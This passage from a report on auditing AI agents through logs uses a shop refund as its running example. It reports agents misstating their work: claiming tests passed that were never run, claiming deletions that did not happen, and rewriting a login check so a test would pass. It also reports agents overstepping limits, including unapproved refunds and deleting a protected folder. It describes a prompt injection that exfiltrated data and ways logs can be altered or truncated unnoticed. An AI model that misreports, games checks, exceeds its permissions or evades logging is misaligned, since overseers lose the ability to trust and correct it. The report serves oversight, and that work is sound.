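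A short report is not a sign of misconduct, because any summary has to leave things out. Gaps in a report are also little help in finding misconduct, since reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code than in other sessions.

Some agents reported actions that were not in the log. One wrote "All tests pass" after only searching the test files, without running any. Another reported that it had submitted changes for review, although it had only inspected a run of automated checks and read some files.

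Agents that do other kinds of work make similar claims. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query allowance and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs on Spotify as requested but stopped before removing others. Its report described the additions but not the unfinished removals. Every statement about the additions could be true, so a reader would need the original request to notice the omission.

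Agents that leave work incomplete often give misleading reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents files to review and found that they left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a report that either claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents in AppWorld that explicitly signal when they are done, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. This percentage excludes tasks the agents completed, so it is not the share of all reports that were false.

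Agents seem to claim success falsely less often when their actions can be independently checked. In τ²-bench, the same study found a false claim rate of 44% to 52% where only the agent could act, and 3% where a separate process could verify its actions. The tasks in these settings also differ, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

An agent's report of failure is more credible than its report of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents had to build or improve other agents. The record contradicted nine of their reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A company can therefore treat such an admission as a good reason to open the log, but it cannot skip the log because an agent claims success, especially since Li and colleagues found that false reports were associated with higher user satisfaction.

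A report can also describe a change accurately and still mislead about what it means. In the study by Qu and colleagues, one agent that had to make a failing test pass rewrote a login check to let everyone through, and presented this as a fix. The report included the new code, with a comment where the real check should have been. A programmer could have spotted the problem by reading the report closely, but not by reading only its opening words, "The test passes".

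### What users notice when they follow each step

Many products show a list of the agent's steps as it works, which gives users more to check than a final report. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed eight people using such agents for five tasks each, including travel planning and online shopping. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the step the agent listed and the one it carried out. In one travel task, the list showed a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9. The study gives no rate for these mismatches.

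Participants failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials. In two of those, the agent had booked a hotel that was arguably a poor choice but not clearly wrong. In the other three, which involved a cooking game, participants saw that the result was off but could not find the step where it went wrong. The researchers had asked participants to judge the agent's work aloud, so participants were probably more attentive than most users. They needed the screenshots to catch the wrong date, because the list of steps was the agent's own description.

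### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Many models write out their thinking before they act. This text, which researchers call a chain of thought, can help explain why an agent did something. In the shop example, the log shows that the agent paid a refund without approval. The chain of thought might show that the agent had read the approval rule and decided to ignore it, or that it had never seen the rule. The shop would block unapproved refunds in the first case and correct the agent's instructions in the second.

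However, the reasoning is text that the model generates, and it may not reflect what produced the action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process behind its answer. Those studies concerned single answers, and a model has many more occasions to state its reasoning during a long run.

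Qu and colleagues describe an agent that deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete" and called this a cleanup of temporary leftovers. The agent may have misjudged the folder, or it may have made up an excuse for a deletion it was going to make anyway. Its words fit both explanations, and the log confirms only that it deleted the folder.

Agent logs often contain little reasoning to read. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contained any text marked as thinking, and half of those passages were 40 characters or shorter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this as a sign that the stored text was a summary rather than the model's full reasoning.

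Agents' stated intentions are also a poor guide to what they did. In sessions where the agent announced a plan, it abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps. In tests by Qu and colleagues, some agents wrote that they would normally run a forbidden command and then did not run it. A reviewer who relied on the agent's reasoning could count violations that never happened and miss violations the agent didn't mention.

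A match between an agent's final report and the plan it announced earlier does not confirm that the agent did what they describe, because the same model wrote both. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. They compared only the order of broad types of action, so this does not prove that the reports were false.

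## What a log must contain before an audit is possible

A log written by software outside the model is better evidence than the agent's own account, but it contains only what its designers chose to record. If the shop's log shows that the agent used the refund tool but leaves out the order number, nobody can tell from it whose order the agent refunded.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggested that companies that run agents and companies that provide tools should both keep activity logs, with more detail for riskier work. They also proposed agent identifiers, which would let a bank or a website recognise when it was dealing with an agent and identify which one. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, designed a record of a model's history, including who approved each version and when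 the company put it into use. Nian and colleagues ask what the log of a single run must contain for an auditor to reach a defensible finding.

An audit finding states what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with a rule, who or what was responsible, and how trustworthy the record is. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so the framework has five conditions: recoverable actions, coverage of the whole run, checkable policies, attributable responsibility and intact evidence.

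### The conditions in the shop example

A log can list every action and still record too little to be useful, so Nian and colleagues measure recoverable actions with two numbers. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the log preserves for those actions. The shop's agent took three relevant actions: it changed the jacket order, tried to change the lamp order and paid the refund. If an auditor needs to know the tool, its inputs, its reply, the time and the run for each action, a log that records only the tool's name and the time for all three actions has 100% coverage and 40% fidelity.

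The log also has to cover the whole run, including failures, retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. In one version of the company email example, a policy check blocks the agent's first draft. The agent rewords it, and a person approves the second attempt. A log of only sent emails would make this look like a routine message. Similarly, the shop's agent paid the refund only after finding the lamp order locked, so a log without failed calls would not show the reason for the refund.

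*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a simple way to keep a record of failures. Software around each tool writes one log entry before the call and another when the call succeeds or returns an error. If the second entry is missing, the auditor knows something interrupted either the call or the logging.

Responsibility for the refund is harder to trace because several parties contributed to it. The customer made a request, the shop gave the agent its tools, the agent chose to pay, and the refund tool sent the payment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that every action should be traceable to the person who delegated it, not just to the credential used to make the call. If the shop's staff and its agent share one account for refunds, the payment records cannot show which of them paid. If the agent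 passes work to a second agent, a log that names only the second agent does not show where the instruction came from.

Blame also depends on how the organisation set up the agent at the time. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which model and instructions the chatbot was using that day and who had approved them. The shop would likewise have to know whether its agent's instructions mentioned the approval rule when the agent paid the refund.

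Intact evidence, meaning a log that nobody has altered unnoticed, supports all the other conditions. Nian and colleagues argue that each of the five conditions can fail while the rest hold, but they have no formal proof that five are enough. They also set no minimum scores, since fidelity that is acceptable for a meeting scheduler may be too low for an agent that moves money.

### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

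The shop requires staff to approve every refund before the agent pays it. To check this rule, an auditor has to know when the agent paid, whether anyone approved that particular refund, and when they approved it. A program could do the checking, so the rule is what Nian and colleagues call a structural policy.

If no entry in the log has a field for approvals, the log looks the same whether a manager approved the refund or nobody did, so the case is undecidable. Recording more refunds without that field would only add more undecidable cases.

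The framework's central proposition generalises this to any field a rule requires. If none of the entries that could help decide the rule contain that field, the log cannot show whether the agent complied. Without the approval field, the shop therefore also cannot check whether a manager approved the larger refunds, whether employees approved refunds on their own orders, or whether an approval had expired before the payment. If four of the shop's eight rules depend on approvals, the shop can check at most the other four.

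Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of a required field. An auditor can still detect some violations when fields are missing. If the shop allowed only approved refunds of up to £50, the £60 payment would break the rule whether or not anyone had approved it.

Evidence from outside the log can also help. The approval field in the shop's database is empty for this refund, but that proves a violation only if the shop's software always fills in the field when somebody approves a refund. A log that records "none" or "refused" is clearer than one with a blank.

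The proposition also covers only rules that a program can check. The framework does not yet extend to rules that require judgement, such as a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer.

### A sample record

These records have no settled format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has received several proposals from individuals. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) would require fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for whole sessions.

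The invented record below describes the shop's refund. Several of its fields come from the format by Ojewale and colleagues. Others come from *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), which tested a service that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Event, run and time | Event 412, run 77, 14:03:07 | Where the action falls in the run |
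| Preceding step | Event 411: address change failed, order locked | What the agent had just encountered |
| Requested by | Customer 2087 | Whose request the agent was handling |
| Agent | Customer service agent, model version 4, instructions version 31 | Which set-up was in use |
| Tool and inputs | Refund, order 58218, £60 | What the agent asked the tool to do |
| Rule | Refund rules, version 6: approval required | Which rule applied that day |
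| Approval | None | Whether anyone had agreed |
| Result | Success, payment 90177 | Whether the action took effect |
| Previous hash and own hash | 7c1e…, e09b… | Whether anyone has altered the entry |

This record is enough to show that the payment broke the approval rule, but not that the order number was wrong. For that, the auditor has to look up the customer's orders and find that the lamp was order 58213. The auditor also needs the conversation to establish that the customer never asked for a refund.

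Shaw's service has an observing mode that records violations but lets the payments through, so a company can see what a rule would block before enforcing it.

Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail establishes the order of events, but that people still have to work out what caused what. For example, the entry for the step before the refund does not prove why the agent paid it.

### Where software can capture events

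Each part of the system can record only what passes through it.

| Capture point | Can record | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text sent to the model and the tool calls it requests | Whether the harness carried out a call, and what the call changed |
| Harness | The user's messages, tool calls, replies and final report | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Tool server | Every call it receives, with the inputs, from any agent | The conversation, and actions that use another route |
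| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made on that computer | The reason for an action, and events on other computers |
| Affected system | The changes that took effect, whoever made them | Often the reason for a change, and sometimes who only read the data |

The harness is the obvious place to start logging. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined agents such as OpenClaw, which run on a user's own computer. The harness typically holds the complete stream of messages, tool calls and results, but shows the user only part of it. If the agent can change the harness's log files, the log is little better as evidence than the agent's own report.

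A company with many agents may prefer to record calls at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agents and their tools. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends this arrangement and explains that the gateway has to examine each call's inputs as well as the tool's name. For example, a command to change how many copies of a service are running is routine, but setting the number to zero shuts the service down. The gateway logs each call and its decision on that call.

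Neither a harness nor a gateway can record what bypasses it. *guardscope* (2026) ran the same workload on eight arrangements of controls and compared their records with those of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Of 15 routes by which an agent could act, five bypassed every control outside the kernel. The study concerned controls that approve or block actions, but the same limit applies to logging. The kernel's records did not include the content of what the agent read or sent.

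A fuller account requires records from more than one place. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that records both an agent's messages to and from its model and the operating system's events. The program links the two using three clues: whether the agent started the process, whether the event came within half a second of the model's reply, and whether the same file name or address appears in both. In one test, instructions hidden on a web page led a coding agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. The program reduced 521 events to 37 linked ones, and a language model identified the attack from these.

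These clues fail when the effect comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a harmful script and schedules it to run every hour. The agent may have finished by the time the computer's scheduler starts the script. The harness log shows the agent scheduling the script but misses the later attack, which an ordinary operating-system log records without the conversation behind it. AgentLoupe attaches a label to the file when the agent writes it, and any program that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. This worked in two case studies, but nobody has measured how often labels go missing or spread to unrelated events.

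The capture points an organisation needs depend on what its agent can do. The shop's agent can only look up orders, change them and pay refunds, so the harness and those tools' records could cover nearly everything. A coding agent that can run any command also needs recording at the operating system level.

### Making changes to the log detectable

Someone who wants to hide the refund might edit the log. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets people add entries but not change or delete them. An outside auditor still has to trust whoever runs the storage.

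A hash chain adds a check that anyone can repeat. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and changing even one character of the text produces a different code. In a chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i-1))

Here e_i is entry number i, h_(i-1) is the hash of the previous entry, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash.

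If somebody changes the refund in entry 412 from £60 to £6, an auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets a different result from the one in the log. The forger could replace the hash of entry 412 too, but the hash of entry 413 depends on the old value and would no longer match. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from entry 412 to the end of the log.

Anyone who controls the whole log can easily alter an entry and rebuild the hash chain. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that takes 0.73 microseconds to add an entry to its chain. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take less than a second. The chain therefore protects against tampering by the log's keeper only if someone else holds a copy of a recent hash, which would not match the rebuilt chain.

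Digital signatures make forgery harder. The logging software signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. A forger without the secret key can rebuild the chain but cannot sign it. Nian and colleagues rank signing as their highest level of protection because outsiders can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. However, an administrator who controls both the log and the key can still sign false entries. Signing an old log also does not show whether someone changed it beforehand.

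### What a valid chain cannot prove

A valid hash chain shows that its entries are consistent with each other, but not that they are true or complete. If the harness never wrote an entry for the refund, the next event would become entry 412, and every hash would still match.

Someone can also remove the newest entries from a plain hash chain without breaking it, because the shorter chain that remains is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but in a plain hash chain that check would not detect this kind of truncation.

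Shaw showed that this can happen by accident. The service in the study saves each decision in a database before it tells the agent whether to proceed. Shaw ran it 70 times, mostly with a deliberate failure such as a database crash or a full disk, and compared the log with a separate record of the decisions each client received. The clients received 125,112 decisions, and none was missing from the log. Shaw then changed one setting so that the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. In five runs with a crash, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, yet all five chains still passed verification.

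A log can also contain an entry for an action that never happened. During the failures, the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client, and another 4,548 arrived after the client library's two-second timeout. An auditor who counted every "allowed" entry as a completed refund could overcount refunds. The log therefore needs a separate entry for the result.

Shaw's test assumed that every tool call passed through the service. According to an IETF proposal that Shaw quotes, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record. Finding missing records requires an independent source. If the card company lists 41 refunds and the shop's log lists 40, the shop knows that one refund is missing from its log. Other actions, such as reading a customer's address, may leave no trace elsewhere, and then the shop has nothing to compare its log with.

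### The cost of recording while the agent works

Detailed logging adds little delay for a single agent. Aegis inspects each tool call before it runs and produces signed, chained records. Nian and colleagues report that over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A user would not notice this delay, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Operating-system-level recording slowed agents by an average of 2.9% in tests by Zheng and colleagues, and by up to 8% in tests by Bao and colleagues.

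The delay from logging matters more when many agents share one log. In Shaw's service, each entry's hash depends on the previous entry, so each entry must wait for the one before it. At low load, saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision, mostly because of messages to and from the database. One customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became excessive. That would support about 290 agents if each made a call every five seconds. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a company's limit could be very different.

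A company also has to decide what happens when the log stops working. It can refuse every action until the log recovers, or let actions continue and leave a marker for the gap. Shaw tested both options with 17,810 calls, some of them during crashes. No call ran without a recorded approval under the first option, and every call left either a normal entry or a marker under the second. The shop might reasonably stop refunds during a failure but still let the agent look up orders. Shaw's service lets actions continue by default, so a shop that never changed the setting would keep paying refunds while the log was down.

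### Evidence of a gap, and recovery without logs

Nobody knows how many agents in use meet the five conditions. Nian and colleagues offer indirect evidence from an automatic scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan reported 617 security findings and classed 44% as critical. Most of the findings involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

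That is plausible, but the scan did not measure logging. A project could check inputs carelessly and still keep an excellent log, or the reverse. Many of the 617 findings may also be false alarms. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives.

The evidence for Aegis is limited too. It blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify only the agent that made a call, not everyone who passed the task along. The researchers built the scanner and Aegis themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed agent.

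*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a way to recover evidence when logs are missing and several agents have contributed to one text. As each agent writes, the software slightly shifts its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later search the text for these patterns and work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When all the agents' names were removed, a separate measure of attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods tested.

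An organisation has to install this method before the agents start writing, so it cannot be applied to earlier runs. It identifies who wrote a text but does not record what the agent did. In the shop, it might confirm that the agent wrote "everything is done", but it could not show that the agent had paid a refund or that nobody had approved it.

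## Tools that record and search agents' activity

Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability*, a directory page updated in November 2026, lists 13 products that record what agents do. Ten are open source or have an open-source edition, and other companies have bought or agreed to buy seven. The directory's editors check each entry against the maker's website or another public source, which can confirm that a feature exists but not that it works. They list their own lab tests of all 13 as pending.

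Tracing platforms record the steps of agents that a company has built itself. Recorders for coding agents do the same for ready-made products such as Claude Code. Model providers and office suite vendors let customers export activity records from their products. Search tools scan large numbers of stored transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour.

### Tracing platforms and OpenTelemetry's conventions

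A tracing platform such as Langfuse, Arize Phoenix or MLflow collects data while an agent works and displays the run step by step. Red Hat, which includes MLflow in its AI platform, says MLflow records the user's prompt, the model's reasoning, the requests its tools made, the replies, and how long each step took. Red Hat describes an agent that created 43 duplicate tickets overnight. The first request had succeeded, but the response timed out, so the agent kept retrying. An engineer could see the first success and the retries in a trace. Red Hat does not name the company involved, so the story is best read as an illustration.

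A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. A span has a name, a start and end time, and a link to the span that started it. These links let the platform draw the run as a tree. A span also has attributes, named values such as the model's name or the type of error.

For different programs to read the same trace, they have to agree on those names. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are an attempt at this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for the agent's work as a whole, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one for each tool call. If the shop's software followed them, the run with the jacket and the lamp would produce these spans, along with one for each call to the model:

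| Span | Default record | Extra record if the shop switches on content |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Agent's name and version, conversation number, model, amount of text processed | The customer's request, the agent's instructions, the final report |
| First order change | Tool's name, times | Jacket order number, new size, the tool's reply |
| Second order change | Tool's name, times, type of error | Lamp order number, new address |
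| Refund | Tool's name, times | Order 58218, £60, the tool's reply |

By default, the software leaves out everything in the last column because, according to OpenTelemetry, the content is often sensitive and bulky, storage costs money, and regulations may limit who can see it. For live systems where these are concerns, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference in the span. An auditor then needs access to both stores, and the company has to keep the content for as long as the trace.

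With only the default record, an engineer could not see the refund's amount or order number. The standard attributes of a tool call also don't include whether a person approved it, so the shop would have to add its own attribute for approvals to be able to check whether its rule on refunds was followed.

A span also exists only if some software creates it. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any tool calls that automatic recording does not cover. If the shop's developers had overlooked the refund tool, the trace would show the two order changes but not the payment.

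### How settled the conventions are

OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions "Development", and they have been changing quickly. In June 2026 the project moved them from its main collection to a separate one so that their maintainers could work at their own pace (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). The attributes above come from the text before the move, so later versions may differ. As of August 21, 2026, the new collection had no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026).

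Products also follow the conventions to different degrees. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, reviewed more than a dozen and found that several used old names or stored numbers as text. Langfuse and OpenInference, the naming scheme behind Phoenix, replaced the standard names with their own. Groves works at Datadog, which sells a competing product, but any product can have the problem Groves warns about. When two programs use different names for the same attribute, a dashboard can show zero without an error message. A manager at the shop who saw zero refunds might conclude that the agent had paid none.

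Tools also differ in whether they record content by default. Langfuse records inputs and outputs, and its *Masking sensitive LLM data* explains how developers can remove sensitive text before it leaves their application. A company therefore has to look at a few of its traces to see whether they contain the details an auditor needs and whether they leave out customers' private data.

### What the shop would notice in its traces

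Suppose the shop has turned on content recording, and an engineer opens the tracing platform without a particular question in mind. The easiest things to find are errors, slow steps and unusual costs. A filter for errors would bring up the failed change to the lamp order if the tool reported it as an error. If the tool instead sent an ordinary reply containing the words "order locked", the span might count as a success.

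The refund would not stand out, because it succeeded on the first attempt and cost no more to process than any other tool call. An engineer might notice forty-three refunds in a row, but would have no reason to open a run with just one.

The platform stores the refund but doesn't evaluate it. A company can add a judge, a second language model that scores each run. Red Hat suggests giving the judge the company's policy documents so that it can flag answers that contradict them. A judge with the shop's refund rules might flag the £60 payment. OpenTelemetry has a standard format for such scores, but Wang points out that another program has to produce them.

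Tracing platforms also do little to stop anyone from altering the record. According to the Agent Security Index, version 21 of Phoenix, released on October 30, 2026, turns on logins by default whenever other computers can reach it. Logins restrict who can see the traces, but whoever runs the server still controls the database.

### Recorders for coding agents

A company that uses Claude Code or Codex did not write the harness, so it can't easily add its own spans. Many such products offer hooks, which are points in a run where the harness starts an outside program, for example just before a tool call. A recorder can use these hooks to copy each event as it happens.

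The Agent Security Index lists two tools that record agents' activity. Agent Beacon records prompts, replies, tool calls, commands, file edits and approvals from more than 20 coding agents. Agentmetry records tool calls in a hash-chained log, flags risky sequences and can block an action before it runs. Users can see these flags without searching for a specific problem, but the flags can cover only sequences that Agentmetry's makers or users anticipated.

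Both programs run on the developer's computer, where a coding agent with broad permissions might be able to access their files. They can send copies of events to a separate security system, which makes tampering easier to detect.

Some agents can also send their own telemetry to a server that the company chooses. According to codenote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*, Claude Code's telemetry includes tool calls and costs, but it includes the text of prompts only if an administrator turns that on. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, sends similar data. According to *Stop guessing what your AI did* by Cribl, which sells software that processes such data, it shows which files Cowork read or changed and whether a person or an automatic setting approved each action. The approval field would provide information that OpenTelemetry's standard attributes leave out.

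### Exports from model providers and office suites

Companies that sell AI products record how customers use those products, and large customers can often export the records. The term "audit log" can be misleading here, because such a log may cover people's use of the product but contain little about what an agent did.

Anthropic lets an organisation's owners export up to 180 days of audit logs, which identify chats by number and omit their titles and contents. An auditor could see that an employee started a chat on Tuesday, but not what Claude did in it. The contents are available through a separate data export.

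Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a customer's software request data from Anthropic, gives customers on the Enterprise plan a fuller record. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, each session record contains prompts, responses, tool activity, the user's verified identity and the times of messages. Anthropic keeps these transcripts on its own servers, so an agent on an employee's computer cannot simply edit them, but the customer has to trust that Anthropic's record is complete.

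Microsoft 365's audit log covers both a company's documents and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. If an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should show that Copilot opened the file on that person's behalf. This lets an investigator find out who has read a confidential document, including people who read only a summary.

Neither product's records label an action as wrong. An investigator can look up what happened by name, file or date, but without such a lead would see a long list of ordinary activity.

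### Searching thousands of transcripts

A company with thousands of agent runs can't practically read them all, so some tools apply the same question to every transcript. One open-source example is Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs built with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI says the tool can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel, and Meridian Labs lists Phoenix, MLflow and Claude Code among the sources it can read.

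Users search transcripts with scanners, which either look for a fixed pattern, such as the name of a tool, or ask a language model a question about them. Meridian Labs gives the example of a yes-or-no question about whether the model appeared to solve its task in a way that went against the user's intent, but warns that this example is too simple for real use. Scanners can also return numbers or categories.

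The shop could load its traces into Scout and run three scanners:

1. A pattern scanner could find every run that contains a refund but no approval. It would flag the £60 refund. If the shop did not log approvals, it would flag every refund.
2. A language model could check whether the final report contradicts any tool's reply. It should find the false claim that the agent had updated both orders.
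3. A language model could check whether the agent did anything the customer had not asked for. This question is broad enough to catch the refund even if nobody at the shop suspected a problem with refunds.

The wrong order number is harder to find. The agent looked up the customer's orders before it acted, so a model might detect the error by comparing those order numbers with the one on the refund, but none of the three questions covers that comparison.

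The second and third scanners also need the conversation and the tools' outputs. If the shop had kept OpenTelemetry's default settings, Scout would have only the names of the tools and could not recover the missing text, whatever question it was given.

Scanners can also make mistakes, so Scout lets users compare a scanner's answers with human labels for a sample of transcripts. A guide that NIST, UK AISI and others contributed to recommends designing and checking scanners in repeated rounds.

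Other search tools help users who don't yet have a question. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and labels each group, so that analysts can see what people use Claude for without reading individual chats. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets a user describe a behaviour in ordinary words and then groups the matching passages. Grouping works best for common patterns. A hundred similar unapproved refunds might form their own group, but a single one would probably be hard to notice in a large group about order changes.

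| Kind of tool | Default record | Protection of the record | Judgement of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing platform | Steps that software reports; contents of messages and tool calls in some products only | Logins and permissions | None, unless the company adds a judge |
| Recorder for coding agents | Tool calls; Agent Beacon also records prompts, file edits and approvals | Hash chain in Agentmetry; both can send copies elsewhere | Agentmetry flags risky sequences |
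| Model provider's export | Anthropic's audit logs omit content; its Compliance API includes sessions | Provider holds the record | None |
| Office suite's audit log | Files that Copilot opened, and for whom | Provider holds the record | None |
| Search tool | Nothing new; it reads existing transcripts | None of its own | Answers users' questions or groups similar behaviour |

### Agent activity missing from products' logs

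Even a log that is on by default can omit what an agent did. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could cause this simply by asking Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files unnoticed.

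It could also happen by accident. Korman had been testing a product that relied on the log and noticed that entries were missing. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had told Microsoft about the problem a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told Korman that it would finish releasing a fix on August 17, 2025. According to Korman, the company had no plans to notify customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the fault as fixed and mentions no direct harm. The lack of known harm is weak reassurance, because an investigator would have used the missing log entries to find any harm. Logs from before the fix may still have gaps.

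A second Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, failed to log changes that people made to agents. Customers use it to build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a simple test, in which the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events. Four kinds of change were missing:

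- changing how users log in to the agent
- changing whether the agent's conversations go to a separate log
- sharing the agent with other people
- publishing a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login, switched off the conversation log, published the new version and then extracted company data as an anonymous visitor. The log would have recorded neither the changes nor the conversation.

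All four events appeared in the log when Datadog repeated the test in October 2025, after Microsoft's fix. In November, the two events concerning logins and the conversation log were missing again. Microsoft said on March 2, 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but eight days later Datadog reported that the two events still appeared only occasionally or not at all.

Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, an independent guide, noted in February 2026 that Anthropic's audit tools did not capture Claude Cowork sessions. AgenticAudit, which sells a way to fill this gap, quotes an Anthropic warning in its *Cowork Integration*: "Do not use Cowork for regulated workloads." A company that bought the Enterprise plan for its audit features would not have found Cowork sessions recorded there.

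Anthropic has since added Cowork and some uses of Claude Code to the Compliance API, announcing the coverage as a beta for Enterprise customers. It may have left beta, since one version of the help page still labels it a beta but another version, which lists more products, does not. In the announcement, Anthropic excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. It mentions the content of web tool calls and of calls through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, but does not say whether the record includes commands that an agent runs on the employee's own computer.

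Gaps can also come from how a customer runs a tool. Langfuse sends data in the background, so a short program may finish before Langfuse has sent everything. If the shop's agent ran in such a program, the last steps of a run could be missing, including the refund. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

The shop could look for such gaps the way Datadog did, by making a test refund every day and checking that it appears in the log. That would detect a total failure, but only for the actions the shop thinks to test. It could also miss an occasional failure. Copilot's log normally recorded ordinary summary requests but sometimes left one out, so a single daily test could have passed while other entries were missing.

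## How an audit turns logs into a measured rate

A company can use logs and search tools to find individual bad runs. To turn those findings into a rate, auditors have to decide which runs count, judge them all by the same rules, and allow for the bad runs they missed.

There is no standard way to turn logs into a measured rate yet. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects current practice from government AI institutes, the research organisation METR and others, with examples mostly from tests. Content moderation is a closer model, because social media companies also have to measure rare violations among huge numbers of ordinary events.

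### Rules, samples and reviewers

Suppose the shop's agent ran 1,000,000 times last year, and the shop wants to know how many runs were bad. The audit starts with a list of every run, including those that crashed. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs in their worked example, which looked for refusals in a security test. Removing them from an audit of harm could hide the worst cases, since Trofimov and Novikov found that agents often did lasting damage after a step failed halfway. Other exclusions change what the rate means. Sharma and colleagues left out conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so their rates for Claude do not cover deliberate misuse.

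The shop then writes its rules and a severity scale, ideally with examples of what does and doesn't belong at each level:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Within the request and the rules | Changes the jacket to the size the customer wanted |
| Minor | Breaks a rule, but nobody loses anything | Adds an unrequested note to an order |
| Moderate | Someone has to repair the result | Sends a parcel to the wrong address |
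| Severe | Someone loses money or private data | Refunds £60 to a stranger |
| Undecidable | The log lacks a necessary field | Pays a refund, with no record of whether anyone approved it |

The shop might count moderate and severe runs as bad. It should report undecidable runs separately, because they can outnumber the bad ones. If 2% of runs (20,000) were undecidable and the reported rate of bad runs was 0.05%, the true rate could be as high as 2.05%.

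The auditors then draw a random sample in which every run on the list has a known chance of selection. A targeted search can't replace this sample. *Hodoscope* (2026) steers reviewers towards actions that are common in one group of runs and rare in others, and on three test sets it led to a confirmed problem within the first four actions. This finds problems efficiently, but the selected actions are far worse than average, so the share of bad ones among them doesn't measure the rate for the whole log.

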